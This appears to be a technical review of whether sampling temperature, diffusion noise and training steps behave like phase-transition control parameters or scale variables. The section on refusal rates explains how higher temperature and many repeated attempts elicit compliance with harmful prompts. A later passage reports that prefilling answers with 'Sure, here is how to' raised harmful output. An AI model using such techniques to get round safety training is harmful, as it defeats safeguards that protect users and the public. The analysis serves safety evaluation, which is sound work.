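Applying a temperature T to each token is not equivalent to applying it to whole texts, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the belief that it is a "common misconception". The token-wise rule adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a token before raising the sum to the power 1/T, so it favours tokens with many mediocre continuations. Tempering whole texts raises the probability of each continuation to that power before adding them up, which favours tokens with a few very probable continuations. Karan and Du approximated the second rule by repeatedly rewriting a text from a random point onwards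 and accepting or rejecting the new version. On mathematics problems, this brought models trained without reinforcement learning close to the accuracy of models trained with it.

At each step, the sampler divides by a normalizer, which is the sum of the tempered probabilities. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the two rules agree only if the product of these normalizers is the same for every text. In the example, the first normalizer is 0.52, and the second is 0.5 after A but 1 after B, so the products differ.

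The Ising chain with no field meets the condition. Each spin has the same probability of matching the previous spin whether that spin is up or down, so the normalizers do not vary. Sampling the chain one spin at a time at temperature T therefore gives exactly the chain with coupling K/T. This equality fails when there is a field, because up and down spins then have different probabilities of being repeated.

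Cooling a system in equilibrium always lowers its average energy, but because of this mismatch, cooling can raise the average energy of generated text. Arnold and colleagues define the energy of a text as minus the logarithm of its probability at T = 1. In the example, the average energy rises from 1.09 at T = 1 to 1.12 at T = 0.5 and 1.20 near zero. Arnold and colleagues found the same reversal, a negative heat capacity, in a small Pythia model at very low temperatures. One could define a different energy that fits the token-wise output, but it would change with T, and they point out that a valid energy can't.

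Nakaishi and colleagues also stress that their formula applies to single tokens, conditioned on the tokens before them. Unlike a spin in a magnet, which responds to neighbours on both sides, a token never responds to what comes after it. Sampling temperature is therefore the control parameter of a process out of equilibrium. Such processes can also have phase transitions, so this doesn't settle whether language models have one, but results proved for magnets in equilibrium need a separate argument before they apply to text.

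### Short outputs

In 2024, Arnold and colleagues looked for temperature transitions in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. They took one sentence from a web page as the prompt, generated 20,480 continuations of ten tokens at each temperature, and measured how easily an ideal observer could distinguish outputs at neighbouring temperatures. The measure peaked at T ≈ 0.02 and T ≈ 0.5. They describe the output as frozen below the first peak, sensible between the two, and random above the second.

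Both peaks can arise without interaction between tokens. The peak at 0.02 would be expected if two tokens somewhere in the continuation were nearly tied, with scores a few hundredths apart. Arnold and colleagues prefer to call the one at 0.5 a "crossover", and compare it to the Schottky anomaly, a bump in the heat capacity of systems with a finite number of energy levels. They also saw such a change in a model that draws words by overall frequency and ignores the neighbouring words. They varied neither output length nor network size in this experiment, but the word-frequency model is good evidence that the change is not collective.

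A short calculation shows why a single token can produce a fairly steep threshold. Suppose one token leads M rivals, all with equal scores, by a margin Δ. Its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + M e^{-\Delta/T}},$$

which is 50% at T = Δ/ln M. With 50,000 rivals, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, and Δ = 10.8, the midpoint is at T = 1. The probability falls from 90% to 10% between T = 0.83 and T = 1.25, simply because the rivals are so numerous.

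Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, tested GPT-2 on 20 factual prompts while varying the temperature T from 0.1 to 2.5. As T increased, the average probability of the top token fell from 0.95 to 0.02, and the entropy of the next-token distribution rose from 0.2 to about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15.6 for that vocabulary. Both curves were smooth, with a crossover region around T = 0.7 to 1.2. Bhattacharjee and Lee conclude that the change is gradual, which is correct for what they measured. But they looked only at the next token, whose probabilities are smooth functions of T for a finite vocabulary, so the experiment could not have found a phase transition even if long texts have one.

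### Long outputs

The main evidence for a true transition comes from Nakaishi and colleagues. The first version of their paper, also from 2024, used texts of 512 words, and the 2026 revision doubles the length and adds more models. They replace each word with its part of speech, one of 18 tags, and measure how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another at a later position. In texts from Pythia 160M at T = 0.4, this correlation levels off above zero as the distance grows. At T = 1 it falls roughly as the distance to the power −0.2, and at T = 1.6 it falls faster, though they can't tell whether the decay is exponential.

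Another measure is the number of peaks in the frequency spectrum of the tags. A text that repeats a nine-tag phrase has peaks at multiples of 1/9. Below T ≈ 1, the number of distinct peaks in the average spectrum grows in proportion to text length. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and models of five other languages gave similar results.

Nakaishi and colleagues' study is the only temperature study of trained models that varies both output length and model size and finds that the difference between the two sides of the threshold grows as texts get longer, as a phase transition requires. However, they do not rescale the curves for different lengths onto one another or track whether the threshold moves as length increases.

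Two other findings from Nakaishi and colleagues would be expected even without a transition. A well-trained model at T = 1 reproduces the statistics of its training text, including any power-law correlations. Training also minimizes prediction error at T = 1, so the model is almost certain to predict real text best at that temperature, a result they take as a sign that natural language is critical.

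In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (January 2025), Youran Sun and Babak Haghighat varied model size across six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and kept the output at 1,024 tokens. The prompts were passages from Wikipedia. They defined a text's energy by adding up how closely the vectors of each pair of tokens align, with lower values for more closely related tokens. In all six models, the energy rose without a jump as temperature increased to T ≈ 1.2, which they describe as the behaviour of a second-order, or continuous, transition. Above 1.2, the energy stayed high in the three larger models and fell in the three smaller ones.

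A larger network, like a wider one, is a different system rather than a larger sample of the same one. The common threshold therefore shows that the effect is robust across the family, but not that the change would sharpen in longer texts. The six models may share a threshold because they share a tokenizer and training fits all of them to similar text at T = 1. Sun and Haghighat also fit a power law to the energy just below the threshold, with exponents from 0.49 to 0.62 across the models, but a fit at one output length can't distinguish a singularity from a smooth bend.

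In their October 2026 study, Kühn and Rosenow replaced the trained network with a grammar that builds each text as a tree, like the random hierarchy model, and computed the exact probability of every next token. The main grammar has 16 symbols and produces texts of 1,024 tokens, and they sampled 20 million texts at each temperature. They measured the mutual information between the last token and each earlier one, meaning how much one reveals about the other.

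At every temperature tested, mutual information fell roughly as a power of distance. The exponent rose smoothly with the temperature T, with no threshold where the power law appeared or gave way to another form. The power law's fitting error was about 10% of an exponential's at T = 1 and above, and about 80% at the lowest temperatures. In versions where the grammar forbids certain combinations, the exponent stopped rising at high temperatures because tempering can't make an impossible token possible.

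This weakens the inference from power laws to criticality, but it is weaker evidence against a transition in language models. At high temperatures, the correlations fell below the sampling noise so quickly that as few as three levels of the tree could be used in the fit. Kühn and Rosenow compared grammars whose texts were 243, 256 and 1,024 tokens long, but did not test whether a transition sharpens as the texts of a single grammar get longer.

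The fixed tree also leaves out the feedback that dominates language models at low temperature, where repeating a sentence makes a model more likely to repeat it again. Richer grammars may behave differently in other ways. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a transition in simulations of a grammar whose rules depend on nearby symbols. In related models, as Kühn and Rosenow note, the temperature-like parameter belongs to the grammar itself, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a sampler.

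### Repetition loops and a drifting threshold

Lengthening the text from a fixed language model cannot produce a transition in the strict sense, because that would require the model's window to grow along with the text. The model reads a finite window, and at any T above zero the formula gives every token some probability. The text is therefore a Markov chain with a finite number of states, in which any window can eventually follow any other. By standard theory, correlations in such a chain die out exponentially at long enough distances, and its long-run averages vary smoothly with T. The distance at which correlations die out may still be enormous.

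Farid studied how temperature affects escape from repetition loops. Let Δ be the smallest logit lead that the loop's token has over its closest rival at any point in the cycle. At low temperature T, the chance of leaving the loop during one cycle is about m·e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>, where m is the number of exits with that margin. Farid calculated the escape probability exactly for twelve GPT-2 loops and found that it followed this law, though the slope of its logarithm against −1/T was 5% to 12% above the measured Δ.

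If the margin stays fixed, half the texts have escaped after N cycles at the temperature

$$T_{1/2} \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}.$$

For Δ = 5 and m = 3, this threshold temperature is 1.18 for 16 cycles, 0.71 for 256 and 0.51 for 4,096, so a longer text needs a lower temperature to stay trapped. The threshold in the Ising chain shifts in the same way. Each tenfold increase in length adds a constant amount to the coupling at which the chain looks magnetized.

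Real margins grow because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Farid proves that whether a transition exists depends on how fast they grow. If the margin rises by a fixed amount per cycle, a text can stay in its loop forever at any temperature. If the margin levels off, every loop eventually ends. In the intermediate case, the margin in cycle c is Δ<sub>1</sub> + γ ln c. The chance of escape in that cycle is proportional to c<sup>−γ/T</sup>, and the sum of these chances over all cycles is finite only if T < γ. This loop therefore has a sharp threshold at a nonzero temperature, T = γ, with some texts never escaping below it and all texts escaping at or above it.

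To find out which case applies, Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia 160M on 40 prompts with greedy decoding and kept the runs that ended in loops. The margins grew at first and then levelled off, so the threshold keeps falling as 1/ln N. Larger models needed higher temperatures to leave the same kind of loop.

Loops of this kind could produce much of what Nakaishi and colleagues saw. With the same illustrative values, Δ = 5 and m = 3, half the texts escape the loop within 34 cycles at T = 1, but within about 5,100 cycles at T = 0.5. A text of 1,024 tags has room for only 114 repetitions of a nine-tag phrase. At T = 0.5, the sum of its correlations would therefore keep growing through the end of the measured range, though it would level off in a much longer text.

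Measuring the drift would help tell the two accounts apart. In this example, doubling the number of cycles from 57 to 114 lowers the threshold by about 11%, which is easy to miss when sampling temperatures 0.1 apart. If the threshold stayed near 1 as texts grew from 1,000 to 100,000 words, within a context window large enough to hold them, escape from loops with levelled-off margins could not explain it.

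Many deployed models do not use plain temperature sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the fewest most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. If the loop's token alone reaches p, the sampler discards every exit and the loop becomes permanent. With p = 0.95, Δ = 5 and a single rival, this happens at any T up to 1.7, and additional rivals lower that limit. The argument from Markov chains no longer applies, because some tokens now have probability zero. A threshold measured with top-p sampling can therefore differ in kind from one measured without it.

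### Whether temperature can act as a scale

Temperature has only one of the three properties of a scale variable, which is that its steps compose. For fixed scores, dividing by 0.5 twice is the same as dividing by 0.25. It lacks the other two properties. Dividing by T loses no information, because multiplying by T recovers the original scores, and no coupling changes to keep the output the same.

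In the field-free Ising chain, changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the unit of distance. Repetition loops in language models come close to this equivalence. The chance of staying in a loop depends on text length N and temperature T only through Ne<sup>−Δ/T</sup>, where Δ is the loop's margin. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 therefore has the same effect as making the text 148 times shorter for a loop with Δ = 5, but only 20 times shorter for a loop with Δ = 3. Because a language model falls into loops with many different margins, no single change of length can replace a change of temperature across all its texts.

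On a tree, the equivalence fails even in a simple model. Kühn and Rosenow approximate their grammar by Ising spins on a binary tree, where each link passes on a fraction q of the correlation. Two tokens r places apart are about 2 log<sub>2</sub> r links apart, so mutual information falls as r<sup>−α</sup>, with

$$\alpha = -\frac{4\ln q}{\ln 2}.$$

If heating lowers q from 0.9 to 0.8, α rises from 0.61 to 1.29. Changing the units of r doesn't change α, so the effect of temperature can't be mistaken for a change of scale. In this model q depends on a physical temperature, and Kühn and Rosenow warn against equating that temperature with the sampler's T.

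Sun and Haghighat propose another link to scale, in which text generation is itself a renormalization group flow. They suggest that each new token moves the text one step from human language towards an equilibrium they call machine language. Under the definitions used here, this process is ordinary relaxation over time, because adding a token lengthens the text without coarsening its description.

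### Refusal rates

Experiments on refusal, such as those by Larsen and by Howard and colleagues, have so far found gradual changes with temperature. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on about 5% of the harmful prompts depended on the random seed even at T = 0. The sampler makes no random choices at that temperature, so the variation must come from elsewhere, such as rounding differences between runs or an inconsistent grader, and is best treated as the noise floor of the measurement. In the tests by Howard and colleagues, most refusals under greedy decoding persisted up to T = 2, which suggests that refusing usually scored well above the alternatives.

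Temperature can matter even when an average changes smoothly with it. Suppose that one token decides whether a model refuses a request, and that the logit for refusing is 4 higher than the logit for complying. The chance of compliance is 0.03% at T = 0.5, 1.8% at T = 1 and 12% at T = 2. At T = 1, the chance of getting at least one compliant answer is 9% if an evaluator asks five times and 84% if they ask 100 times.

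With five attempts, at least one compliant answer becomes more likely than not at a temperature of 2.1. This threshold falls to 0.81 with 100 attempts and 0.42 with 10,000. The same logarithmic drift occurs in repetition loops, where it depends on the number of cycles instead of attempts. The number of attempts is part of the observer's resolution, so a safe temperature limit found with five seeds can't be relied on when a user can try thousands of times.

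Testing only at T = 0 has a different weakness, which is that a model can refuse every time at T = 0 and still comply often at ordinary settings. If A stands for refusing and B for complying in the example with A and B, the model complies 40% of the time at T = 1 but never under greedy decoding, even though the compliant answer is its most probable complete text. Greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop. Farid found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved the most mathematics problems within a fixed token limit at T = 0.6, and that at lower temperatures it repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens.

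High temperatures complicate scoring. When a model has only two options, raising T moves their probabilities towards 50% but never past it. If the refusal rate falls from near 100% to well below half, there must therefore be more possible non-refusals than refusals, and at high temperatures most non-refusals are incoherent. Unless the grader counts incoherent answers separately, a threshold in the refusal rate may only mark the temperature at which the model stops producing readable text.

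## Noise level and position in a generated output

Sampling temperature lacks two of the three properties of a scale variable. The noise level in a diffusion model has all three, yet a regenerated image changes class abruptly at a certain noise level, as if noise were a control parameter. Language models show similar jumps when an experimenter removes the end of an answer and has the model regenerate that part.

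### Noise as a scale

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to each image in small steps, often 1,000 of them, until nothing recognizable remains. After t steps, an image x<sub>0</sub> has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where η is pure noise and ᾱ<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 to nearly 0. The network learns to undo these steps. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and works backwards.

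Noise hides fine detail first. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for texture, and in photographs the high frequencies are weaker. Suppose a wave of frequency k has variance k<sup>−a</sup>. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it drowns out the waves above the cutoff

$$\kappa^* = \Big(\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)^{1/a}.$$

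If a = 2, lowering ᾱ<sub>t</sub> from 0.99 to 0.5 lowers the cutoff about tenfold.

*Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this order in small photographs. The study measured how much more accurately a network removes noise at each level when it is also given a particular feature of the image. Low frequencies helped most at high noise, and high frequencies at low noise. The order was less consistent for features that people would name. In models that work directly on pixels, information about an object's outline entered earlier and more strongly than information about its class. Only one of the four ways of encoding images that the study compared gave the order class, outline, edges.

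Noise level meets the criteria for a scale variable if the system is the whole population of images. Its steps compose, since noising with ᾱ = 0.9 and then with ᾱ = 0.8 is the same as noising once with ᾱ = 0.72. Each step loses information. An ideal denoiser changes with the noise level to compensate, so the images it regenerates from any level have the same statistics as the originals. This last point is an inference from the definitions, but Greenspan and colleagues also treat diffusion as a prime example of implicit renormalization. They caution that the parallel is incomplete, partly because diffusion acts on individual samples.

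### Regenerating a single image

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran forward–backward experiments, in which they added noise to a photograph up to step t and then used a diffusion model to remove it. When they added a little noise to a photograph of a leopard, the model produced a leopard with slightly different eyes. When they added more, it produced a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

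To measure the change, they ran 10,000 starting images and their regenerated versions through a separate image classifier and compared its activations layer by layer. Early layers respond to local details and the last layer to the class. Similarity dropped sharply in the last layer around the middle of the noising process but declined smoothly in the early layers. At noise levels beyond the drop, similarity was highest in the early layers.

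Sclocchi and colleagues' finding that small features can outlast the class contradicts part of an earlier account. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel reported that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, as the wave argument suggests. The two findings are compatible if "large" can mean either large in extent or high in a hierarchy of parts. A blurred patch of colour is large in the first sense. The class "leopard" is large in the second, and recognizing it may depend on many small details.

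Showing that the drop is a phase transition requires making the data's hierarchy deeper and checking whether the drop gets sharper. Researchers can do this with an artificial grammar but not with photographs.

### Why the class has a threshold

Sclocchi and colleagues used the random hierarchy model, the tree-shaped grammar introduced earlier, with the root symbol as the class. They assumed a denoiser that has the grammar's rules and uses them optimally, and calculated its inferences with belief propagation. Each noisy token passes its parent a list of probabilities for its original value. The parent combines its children's lists, rules out combinations the grammar forbids, and passes its own list up. Once the messages reach the root, others travel back down, and together they give the probability of every symbol in the tree.

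On average, this reduces to one formula. Let p be the probability assigned to the correct symbol at one level, and p′ the probability one level up. If each symbol has m rules, there are v symbols, and every rule produces a pair, then

$$p' = \frac{p^2 + f\,\frac{m-1}{mv-1}\,(1-p^2)}{p^2 + f\,(1-p^2)},$$

where f is roughly m/v, the share of possible pairs that the grammar allows. At the bottom, p = 1 − ε + ε/v, where ε runs from 0 for no noise to 1 for complete noise.

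With 32 symbols and eight rules each, the formula has three fixed points. At p = 1 the denoiser is certain, and at p = 1/32 it is guessing. Both attract nearby values. Between them lies a fixed point at p ≈ 0.29 that repels nearby values, and it corresponds to ε ≈ 0.73. Starting just below and just above that noise level gives:

| Levels above the tokens | Probability of the correct symbol, ε = 0.72 | Probability of the correct symbol, ε = 0.74 |
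|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The change in the root symbol gets sharper as the tree gets deeper, and the noise level where it occurs converges to a single value, so this is a phase transition in the strict sense. Symbols near the bottom of the tree change smoothly because the denoiser recovers them mostly from nearby tokens.

The threshold exists because the grammar makes errors correctable. Most pairs are forbidden, so a wrong token usually forms a forbidden pair with its neighbour. When the denoiser is nearly certain, each level multiplies the remaining uncertainty by about 2f, which is one half here. If 2f exceeds 1, uncertainty grows up the tree, and in a deep enough tree any noise destroys the class.

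The table has the same form as the one for the square Ising grid, but the noise level replaces the starting coupling, and moving from tokens to parents replaces removing spins. In this calculation, noise is the control parameter and height in the tree is the scale variable.

### Tokens that change together

*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, a follow-up by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), examined which tokens change together when a model regenerates a sample. When a symbol high in the tree changes, a whole block of tokens changes with it. Close to the threshold, it takes more levels before the denoiser either determines the symbol with certainty or has no information about it, and each level doubles the length of the block. The correlation length of the changes therefore diverges at the threshold, by the same argument that gave the crossover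 length of the grid. In simulations of the grammar, correlation curves for different noise levels collapsed onto a single curve when rescaled with the predicted exponent.

The experiments also tested a text diffusion model, which adds noise by masking a fraction of the tokens and then fills them in again. When 30% of the tokens in a passage about a Korean War battle were masked, the regenerated text still described the battle, but with 90% masked it described an archaeological dig. Across 300 passages, the correlation length of the changes rose to seven or eight tokens when about 60% were masked, then fell. In images, correlations between patches peaked 60% to 70% of the way through the noising process.

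The peak does not establish a phase transition in language, although Sclocchi and colleagues conclude that it does. All the passages were 128 tokens long, and the researchers summed correlations only over distances of up to ten tokens. A crossover can also produce a peak of seven or eight tokens. Repeating the experiment with longer passages would show whether the peak keeps growing.

As a control, they applied the same procedure to random fields made of independent waves, which have long-range correlations but no hierarchy. The correlation length of the changes rose steadily with noise until the very end, with no earlier peak. Noise removes detail from fine to coarse in these fields too, so coarse-graining alone doesn't produce the threshold.

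### One knob with two roles

Under these definitions, noise can be both a scale variable and a control parameter, although none of these papers puts it in these terms. Suppose a tenth of the images in a collection show leopards. If an ideal model adds noise to the whole collection and removes it again, a tenth of the new images will show leopards at any noise level, so noise is a scale variable for the population. But as the noise level rises, the chance that a particular leopard image comes back as a leopard falls from nearly 1 to a tenth. Noise is therefore a control parameter for how much a regenerated image depends on its original.

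Moving along a scale can cross a real transition because each step also weakens the evidence about the top of the hierarchy. Whether there is a threshold depends on how the evidence combines. Independent waves disappear one at a time, with no common threshold. In a grammar with enough forbidden pairs, the tokens help determine one another's interpretation until the noise passes a threshold, beyond which the class is lost.

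### Critical windows

The same two roles appear in language models that write one token at a time. Deleting the end of an answer acts as noise, since deletions compose and lose information, and letting the model continue from what remains is the reverse process. If the model wrote the answer itself and continues with the same settings, the rewritten answers have exactly the same distribution as the originals, though a particular answer's conclusion may change. *The two clocks and the innovation window*, a 2026 paper on how generative models learn rules, draws a similar parallel for strings that obey parity rules, where autoregressive models show at specific token positions what diffusion models show at specific noise levels.

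*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) develops a theory that covers both kinds of model. It considers a narrow group of outputs, such as stories about cats, within a broader group, such as stories about pets. An observer can still tell that a lightly damaged story belongs to the narrow group, but a more heavily damaged one could equally have come from anywhere in the broader group. A critical window is the interval between those two levels of damage, and it is where the story becomes specifically about cats during generation.

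Their main bound concerns a level of damage at which the narrow and broad groups look almost alike, while the broad group remains almost perfectly distinguishable from everything else. Regenerating a member of the narrow group from that level gives nearly the same distribution as sampling from the broad group. If the first difference is at most ε and the second at least 1 − ε², measured as total variation distance, the error is at most

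$$\epsilon\,\Big(1 + \frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\Big),$$

where W is the weight of everything outside the broad group relative to the weight inside it. For ε = 0.01 and W = 1, the error is at most 0.017. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, only that each step of damage acts on the result of the last one.

The bound allows some wide windows, and a narrow window can occur without a phase transition. In one of the paper's examples, a model generates one of two texts that differ in h places, and masking hides each token with probability t. The texts become indistinguishable only if all h differences are masked, which has probability t<sup>h</sup>. For h = 10, the chance of telling them apart falls from 90% to 10% as t rises from 0.79 to 0.99. For h = 100, the same fall occurs between 0.977 and 0.999. The window narrows as h grows, but it also moves towards t = 1, much as the apparent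 threshold of the Ising chain moves towards zero temperature.

Li and colleagues describe jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, as cases where safe and harmful answers separate within the first few tokens. They found that starting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers with just a few words of the phrase "Sure, here is how to" made harmful answers much more common. In image models, *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, a 2026 study of diffusion sampling, reports that intervening between denoising steps 200 and 110 changed a sample image dramatically, while intervening earlier had little effect. This comparison is based on looking at sample images.

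### Windows in chains of reasoning

Li and colleagues first checked their theory on a prompt with five blanks to fill in, including whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across a ship. The chance of regenerating the same answers rose sharply at the exact points where the original text fixed each choice.

They then gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 400 questions from each of seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. They cut each solution at a series of points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one point to the next. On the MATH benchmark, windows occurred in 42.2% of Llama's solutions, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's. In one solution, the window occurred where the model first wrote the correct formula. The counts depend partly on the spacing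 of the cutting points, since closer points could split one jump into several smaller ones.

Solutions with windows were less accurate, by between 3 percentage points (Qwen on AQuA, a set of algebra questions) and 73 (Llama on easy science questions). This doesn't show that windows cause mistakes, because on questions that a model usually gets right, windows would be more common in wrong answers even if they had no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. A correct solution starts with a 90% chance of reaching its own answer, so that chance can't jump by 50 percentage points unless it falls first. A wrong solution starts at 10% or less and has to rise to nearly 100%, which leaves more room for such a jump.

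Sampling temperature had no consistent effect on the windows. Li and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and the frequency and size of the jumps changed differently in each model. They had expected no windows at zero or infinite temperature, where the output is fully determined or fully random. Between these extremes, lowering the temperature can make the commitment to an answer sharper but also makes the model less likely to switch answers, and these effects may partly cancel.

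### What the threshold reveals

In the random hierarchy model, the threshold is a property of the data. With 32 symbols, the formula above gives ε ≈ 0.92 for four rules per symbol, 0.73 for eight, and no threshold for 17 or more. Finding a threshold is therefore evidence that the data contain enough redundancy to correct errors. But a single threshold can't identify the grammar, because different combinations of symbols and rules can give the same value.

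The threshold also depends on the type of noise. For the same grammar, Sclocchi and colleagues found it at ε ≈ 0.74 when every token was equally uncertain, but at only about 30% when they masked tokens completely. Masking spreads uncertainty unevenly across tokens, even when the average per token is the same. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, show that different types of noise can be compared by the information each position carries. They consider data that consist of e<sup>κd</sup> random strings of d bits. With κ = 0.2 and d = 100, there are about 490 million strings, and it takes about 29 visible bits to identify one. For masking, random bit changes and Gaussian noise, the threshold lies where each position carries κ units of information on average. The width of the transition still depends on the type of noise, shrinking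 as 1/d for masking and as 1/√d for the other two.

A step number is even less informative, because a schedule that adds noise faster reaches the threshold sooner. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a criterion that does not depend on the schedule. The threshold also depends on which event the experimenter counts. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes two definitions. The first is the moment when a sample commits to a class, which forward–backward experiments measure. The second is the moment when separate basins emerge in the landscape that guides denoising. Even the second definition can give two different times, because new basins may form before the original one loses its simple bowl shape.

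Even the order in which features are settled can depend on how noise is applied. Li and colleagues prove that masking positions in a suitable order can produce any desired hierarchy. In their test with five blanks, the choice between pirate and ninja is at the top of the hierarchy only because it comes first in the text. An early critical window therefore doesn't show that a decision is more fundamental than later ones, or that the network represents it at a higher level.

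A network's weights are the same on both sides of a noise threshold, so the threshold does not mark a change in the network. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that the separation into classes is already present in the ideal denoiser for the full population of data. A trained network's errors can still shift the threshold. For one family of distributions, the survey finds that small errors do this only if they lie along the direction that separates the classes. Two networks trained on the same images could therefore have the same threshold but make quite different errors in other directions.

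## Fine-tuning steps

The number of fine-tuning steps acts as a resolution in one well-understood case, where the network's features stay fixed and training only adjusts how the network combines them. It does so even though every step changes the network's weights, which makes the number of steps look like a clear case of a control parameter.

### Training time as a spectral cutoff

Suppose a very wide network learns a target function by gradient descent on half the mean squared error. Training barely alters such a network's kernel, so the kernel's eigenmodes and eigenvalues λ<sub>k</sub> stay fixed, and the error in each mode shrinks independently of the others. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the error in mode k by 1 − ηλ<sub>k</sub>. After t steps the error is

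$$e_k(t) = (1-\eta\lambda_k)^t\,e_k(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}\,e_k(0).$$

For η = 0.1, three modes with different eigenvalues behave as follows:

| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant 1/(ηλ) | Error left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 37% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

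After t steps, the network has learned the modes with eigenvalues well above 1/(ηt) and has learned little of those well below it. More training lowers this cutoff, so the network can fit finer structure in the same target.

If the system is the target function, training time therefore has two of the three properties of a scale variable. Its steps compose, because 100 steps followed by 200 more shrink every error by the same factor as 300 steps. Stopping early also loses information in practice. Two targets that differ only in the mode with λ = 0.01 produce almost the same network after 10 steps, because the network has learned only 1% of the difference. Training time lacks the third property, a coupling that changes to compensate for the lost detail.

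A closely related method, ridge regularization, does have such a coupling. Ridge regression assumes that the data contain noise of variance σ² and so tolerates some error on them. With P data points it learns a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2/P}$$

of mode k, while training for t steps learns a fraction 1 − e<sup>−ηλ<sub>k</sub>t</sup>. For small eigenvalues the two fractions are λ<sub>k</sub>P/σ² and λ<sub>k</sub>ηt, so they match when ηt = P/σ². With both cutoffs at 0.1, ridge regression learns 91%, 50% and 9% of the three modes in the table, and 100 steps of training learn 100%, 63% and 10%. The two fractions never differ by more than about 0.2. In this setting, training for longer has much the same effect as collecting more data.

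That coupling is the noise parameter σ², which Howard, Jefferson and colleagues adjust in the scheme for removing unlearnable modes described earlier. An unlearnable mode acts like extra noise because it still contributes to the network's outputs but the data can't determine it. As a rough guide, each removed mode adds its eigenvalue to σ², so 10,000 modes with eigenvalue 0.00001 would add 0.1. If the removed modes are correlated, the correction also varies from input to input. The calculation concerns the amount of data, and extending it to training time is an inference from the match between the two formulas. Stopping training early does not make this correction by itself.

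Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the rescaling step that the earlier scheme lacks. After removing the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, they stretch the numbering of the remaining modes so that the highest number is the same as before. This takes the place of stretching a magnet's unit of length. They assume that the eigenvalues fall as a power law, λ<sub>k</sub> ∝ k<sup>−1−α</sup>, as they do for many real datasets. The number of learnable modes is then

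$$k_P = (P/\kappa)^{1/(1+\alpha)},$$

where κ is their symbol for the noise parameter. Putting ηt in place of P/κ gives the equivalent for training time. With α = 1, ten times as many steps resolve about 3.2 times as many modes.

They also add a weak interaction between modes, which could come from finite width or a different loss function, and ask whether it grows or shrinks along the flow. This depends on the target, whose squared coefficients they assume fall as k<sup>−1−β</sup>. When β is positive, the interaction matters less as the dataset grows, so networks that differ in such details end up with the same scaling law. When β is negative, the non-interacting theory is unstable and the details matter.

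For positive β, the unlearned part of the target falls as (ηt)<sup>−β/(1+α)</sup>, a smooth power law with no characteristic number of steps. A threshold can appear if the measured behaviour depends on a single mode, but it won't be sharp, because any mode takes 22 times as many steps to be 90% learned as to be 10% learned, whatever its eigenvalue. A fixed kernel therefore can't by itself explain a behaviour that goes from rare to usual between steps 100 and 150, although a steep scoring rule could.

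In *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024), Howard, Klinger and colleagues apply a similar idea to a network's parameters. They interpret training as a renormalization flow in reverse, from coarse to fine. They train an ensemble of wide networks, then coarse-grain it by resetting the parameters that the data constrain least, which approximately undoes the training. This works cleanly in very wide networks, where training adds detail without changing the modes.

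### When the features change

In most networks, learning also changes the kernel. In the simplest example, the output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the target is 1. If both weights start at 0.01, they grow very slowly at first, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other. As they grow, the kernel's eigenvalue, a² + b², rises from 0.0002 to 2, which speeds up learning.

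With η = 0.1, the output rises from 10% to 90% of the target between about steps 35 and 57, a 1.6-fold increase in steps, compared with a 22-fold increase for a fixed kernel. If both weights start at 0.0001, the rise happens between about steps 81 and 103, which takes just as long but looks more sudden on a graph that starts at zero.

The gradient points towards the target from the first step, so training favours the new state throughout. The change comes late only because the weights start small. A threshold at step 46 or 92 therefore measures how long the weights take to grow, not when the data began to favour the new behaviour.

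### Grokking as a phase transition

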